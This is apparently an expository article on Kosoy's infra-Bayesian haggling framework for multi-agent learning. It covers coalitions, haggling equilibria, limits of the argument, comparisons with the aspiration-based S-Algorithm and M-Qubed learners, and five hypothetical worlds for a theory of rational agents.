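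- If the first agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, it may reach a demand of 1 while the second still wants much more. They could end up at payoffs of 1 and 2.5, but 1 each is more likely, because ⊤ is a simple hypothesis that nothing can refute.

The second conjecture is that in any two-player game, a stable cycle is either close to Pareto-efficient or gives one agent only what it can guarantee itself while the other plays a best response to it. Permanent mutual defection falls into the latter case, so proving the conjecture would not rule it out. One would also have to show that suitable priors make mutual defection rare.

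In some other games, an agent that gives up on agreement does less harm. Suppose two friends prefer different pubs, but each would rather share either pub than sit alone in the preferred one. Similar agents should end up dividing their evenings between the two pubs. If one agent always goes to its favourite pub, the other will learn to join it, and both will be better off than if each insisted on its own favourite.

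Priors that favour simple hypotheses may also help agents find the same outcome. In one of the essay's examples, three players win a prize if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Most people choose ABC. Haggling agents with such priors would probably settle on a simple ordering too, which might explain what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points.

### Coalitions and haggling equilibrium

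With three or more players, some can reach an agreement without the others. In an example from the essay, each of three players names one of the other two. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets 0. Otherwise everyone gets 1/3. All three start by demanding 5/12. Eventually two of them name each other, and neither has a reason to change after that.

The result is Pareto-efficient, since any other outcome would leave at least one member of the pair worse off. But before play starts, each player has a 2/3 chance of being in the pair, so their expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18. Each would get more, 1/3, if they all avoided pairing up.

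Haggling can also end inefficiently. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they ask for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets 0, whatever he asks for. In all other cases, everyone gets 0. Each player begins by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at about the same rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there. The payoffs are then (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would be better for all three.

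The essay generalises these examples. A coalition C can secure the payoffs v if its members have a joint distribution α over their own actions that gives each member i an expected reward of at least vᵢ, even if outsiders coordinate their moves with the members' moves. Outsiders can do this because the members follow a fixed cycle that anyone can learn. In matching pennies, for example, a matcher who alternates between heads and tails secures only −1, because an opponent who knows the cycle can win every round.

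A stable cycle should then divide the players into coalitions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which form in this order. As *Infra-Bayesian haggling* defines it, the payoffs v must satisfy two conditions for every coalition Cₘ:

- Cₘ can secure its members' payoffs, given what the earlier coalitions have already settled on.
- No group within Cₘ could, at that point, have secured more for every one of its own members.

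Kosoy calls this a haggling equilibrium. In the last example, (2, 2, 0) is one, with Alice and Bob as the first coalition. So is (3, 3, 1), with all three in a single coalition. But (1, 1, 3) is not, because Alice and Bob could secure 2 each without Charlie. In the game of naming partners, a payoff of 1/3 each is not one either, since any two players can secure 5/12 each.

The definition allows inefficient outcomes with two players. In the stag hunt, two hunters who form a coalition get 4 each, but two hunters who each settle on hunting rabbit alone also satisfy both conditions and get only 3 each. Efficiency therefore has to come from how the agents learn.

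Kosoy notes that every two-player game has at least one Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium. Any efficient payoffs can result from such an equilibrium if they give each player at least what it could secure alone. She does not know whether the same is true for games with more players.

### Weak points of the argument

Nobody appears to have published a proof of either conjecture or a simulation of haggling agents. Kosoy, who supervised the work, later reviewed *Infra-Bayesian haggling* and says that her review is therefore hardly impartial. She calls the argument informal and says it does not yet amount to a rigorous conjecture. One reason is that the essay does not define when password lengths "vary enough".

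The argument depends on a particular learning rule. The essay describes this as the greatest obstacle to a natural theory and expresses hope of replacing the rule with an abstract condition that many learners satisfy. That condition would have to be stronger than the guarantee in the first proposition, because the agents satisfied that guarantee in both the successful and the failed run.

At a fixed γ, the password D is worth 1 + γ and DD is worth slightly less, 1 + γ², so an agent that strictly follows step 2 would always try D first. The argument for the first conjecture assumes instead that agents choose among passwords at random, which they do only if they ignore such small differences.

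The agents also have to agree on timing. In the prisoner's dilemma, completing their passwords in the same round may not be enough. Suppose the agents' demands fit a three-round cycle in which the second agent defects alone once. If each enters the cycle at a random point, their positions match only one time in three. Otherwise the second agent defects when the first expects cooperation, and the first agent's hypothesis fails. The agents may also have used up many of their passwords while still demanding too much. The essay suggests looser hypotheses that allow any deviation that does not lower their value, but does not show that these are enough.

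Sharp hypotheses cannot describe chance. If a partner defects at random in 1 per cent of rounds, the closest sharp hypotheses are patterns such as 99 cooperations followed by one defection, which the partner will soon break. Only a hypothesis that allows a defection in any round, such as ⊤, is sure to survive. Mistakes would cause the same problem. If two cooperating agents each made a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, their cooperation would last about 50 rounds on average before a mistake refuted one of their hypotheses. General infra-RDPs can describe chance, but agents that use them need a statistical test to decide when a hypothesis has failed. Extending the algorithm to such hypotheses is one of the essay's open problems.

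The policies are also deterministic, which weakens the guarantee in games where players need to randomise. In matching pennies, ⊤ is worth −1 to a haggling agent, although the maximin payoff is 0. The result for two-player zero-sum games therefore does not extend to haggling agents in their present form.

An opponent can also take advantage of a haggling agent by being stubborn. Suppose the opponent accepts only the cycle that gives the agent 1.33 and itself 2.33, and defects until the agent complies. Every hypothesis with a value above 1.33 will eventually fail. If the agent has a suitable hypothesis for this cycle, it will then accept 1.33, because ⊤ is worth only 1. A player that knew its partner was haggling could therefore gain by not haggling. So two haggling agents that cooperate are not, in general, in equilibrium in their choice of learning algorithm.

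Kosoy raises a different concern, that haggling looks like trial and error and does not involve learning how the other agent thinks. An agent that tries passwords until one works doesn't learn why it worked, so it would have to start again with the next partner, even an exact copy of the last. The algorithm also relies on agents meeting the same partner repeatedly. In a population game where players meet strangers but can see their histories, no pair can settle into a lasting agreement. The essay suggests that agents in such a game might need hypotheses about what share of the population is cooperative.

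### Learners that lower their aspirations

Kosoy compares haggling with an older family of learning rules, in which a player lowers its aspiration level when its rewards are disappointing. For one such rule, *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) proves the kind of result that is missing for haggling. The players don't know the game or what the others do, and see only their own rewards.

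The rule, called the S-Algorithm, starts with a high aspiration α. If the last reward was at least α, the player repeats its action. Otherwise, it chooses an action at random. After each round, the aspiration moves towards the latest reward r:

α becomes λα + (1 − λ)r,

where λ is a number slightly below 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no outcome satisfies both players while their aspirations are above 2. Players who choose mostly at random earn about 1.5 on average, so their aspirations gradually fall towards that level. Once both aspirations are between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. As soon as they happen to cooperate in the same round, they keep cooperating forever.

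If the aspirations fell too fast, they might drop below 1 before this happened, and then mutual defection would be satisfactory too. Crandall and Goodrich calculate how slowly they must fall. Call an outcome ε-efficient if no other outcome would give every player more than ε extra. While the players' aspirations pass through a band of width ε just below the efficient payoffs, only ε-efficient outcomes can satisfy everyone. If an aspiration falls by at most δ per round, this takes at least ε/δ rounds. With n players and m actions each, players who choose at random hit a given outcome with probability 1/mⁿ per round. So if they are free to hit a suitable outcome in all of these rounds, they miss it every time with probability at most

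(1 − 1/mⁿ)^(ε/δ).

For the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.5, sixteen rounds are enough, since (3/4)¹⁶ is about 0.01. This requires λ to be about 0.99. With ten players who have two actions each and the same range of rewards, λ would need to be about 0.99996, so aspirations would fall roughly 300 times more slowly.

The theorem covers a large class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, but excludes some games in which a player can always get a fairly high reward from one action. In the stag hunt, for example, suppose one hunter starts with an aspiration of 4, the other starts with 20, and λ is 0.99. The first hunter's aspiration falls to 3 after roughly 110 rounds, while the second's is still well above 4. The first hunter is then satisfied with rabbit whatever the second does, so it hunts rabbit forever. Haggling agents whose priors differ greatly could fail in a similar way.

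Crandall and Goodrich also tested a version in which a satisfied player occasionally raises its aspiration again, so that it can adapt if the game or the other players change. In a two-player social dilemma with four actions each, the players settled on full cooperation 86.6 per cent of the time, on two closely related efficient outcomes 8.4 per cent of the time, and on an inefficient outcome the remaining 5 per cent. In a game where the two players preferred different ways of coordinating, they settled on one player's favourite half of the time and the other's the rest of the time.

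These players have no hypotheses and no worst-case guarantee. M-Qubed, a later algorithm described in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011), adds such a guarantee. Its players see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, as in the open problem about robust learners. An M-Qubed player estimates the long-run reward of each action, given what everyone did in the last round or the last few rounds. It starts every estimate at the highest possible value and corrects the estimates as it plays. If its accumulated loss relative to its maximin payoff ever reaches a fixed limit L, it switches permanently to its maximin strategy.

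If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the maximin payoff is v, the player's expected average payoff over t rounds is therefore at least v − (L + v)/t. If L is 500 and v is 0.5, the expected average after 10,000 rounds falls short of v by at most about 0.05. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew the player's current strategy, M-Qubed's average payoff reached the maximin payoff after about 3,500 rounds.

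When M-Qubed players met each other, they came close to the Nash bargaining solution in nine of ten two-player games, including the stag hunt. This solution is the achievable payoffs that maximise the product of the two players' gains over their maximin payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. In the tenth game, where the players have to take turns to be rewarded, they succeeded only when they considered more than one previous round. When Crandall and Goodrich removed or changed parts of the algorithm, the version without the high initial estimates did worst. This supports the idea that optimism helps similar learners to cooperate, but the evidence is experimental and comes from a different algorithm.

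M-Qubed also had the highest average reward in a tournament of 17 algorithms across twelve games. But it came tenth in a game where the players preferred different outcomes, because algorithms that held out for their own preferred outcome did better. A stubborn opponent could exploit the same weakness in haggling agents.

### Why the uncoupled-dynamics theorem does not apply

Haggling agents are uncoupled, since each needs to know only its own rewards. But Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers only smooth, deterministic rules without memory, so it does not apply to them. Haggling agents remember the whole history, choose among hypotheses partly at random and change their behaviour abruptly when a hypothesis fails. This makes them similar to the random searches with memory that Hart and Mas-Colell later used to reach equilibrium.

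The theorem also concerns Nash equilibria of the stage game, while haggling agents aim for efficient payoffs in the repeated game. Uncoupled players can reach efficient payoffs, since players who use the S-Algorithm do so in many games without seeing what the others do.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a more relevant result: if players do not know each other's rewards, no pair of algorithms is an efficient learning equilibrium in all games. A proof that haggling agents reach efficient outcomes would not contradict this, but it would have to assume that all players use the haggling algorithm.

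### Five possible theories of many agents

Kosoy distinguishes five forms that a theory of rational agents might turn out to take, and gives each the name of an imaginary world:

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Nihiland | No coherent theory exists, even for a single agent. |
| Discordia | A theory exists for single agents but not for several. |
| Linguistica | A theory of several agents exists, but agents fall into types, and only agents of the same type have strong guarantees when they meet. |
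| Economica | One theory covers all agents, but it includes requirements that make sense only for agents that interact. |
| Harmonia | One theory covers all agents, and it follows entirely from requirements on single agents. |

She considers Nihiland and Discordia unlikely and the other three plausible. Reflective oracles illustrate Linguistica, because the convergence results hold for players who share an oracle. Different oracles correspond to different types. If people formed such a type, an AI system meant to serve them would have to learn what that type was.

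Haggling could lead to Economica or to Harmonia. In Economica, researchers would make convergence to a haggling equilibrium a separate requirement and look for algorithms that meet it with little data and computation. In Harmonia, this convergence would follow from good single-agent guarantees, so even learners designed without considering other agents would achieve it.

A theorem that derived efficient outcomes from a natural single-agent condition would be strong evidence for Harmonia. The failed run of the prisoner's dilemma shows that the essay's first proposition cannot be that condition. A stronger condition might also require a rich enough prior, but a single agent would need to have a reason to adopt that prior.

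Telling Linguistica from Economica requires knowing what happens when agents differ slightly. If small differences between their priors or learning rules barely lower their payoffs, one theory could cover them all, as in Economica. If even slightly different agents fall back to their maximin payoffs, they belong to different types, as in Linguistica. In the two runs above, one extra letter in one agent's password lowered both long-run payoffs from 2 to 1, but those agents had only one password each. A simulation could give the agents thousands of passwords, make their priors gradually less alike, and measure how quickly their payoffs fall.
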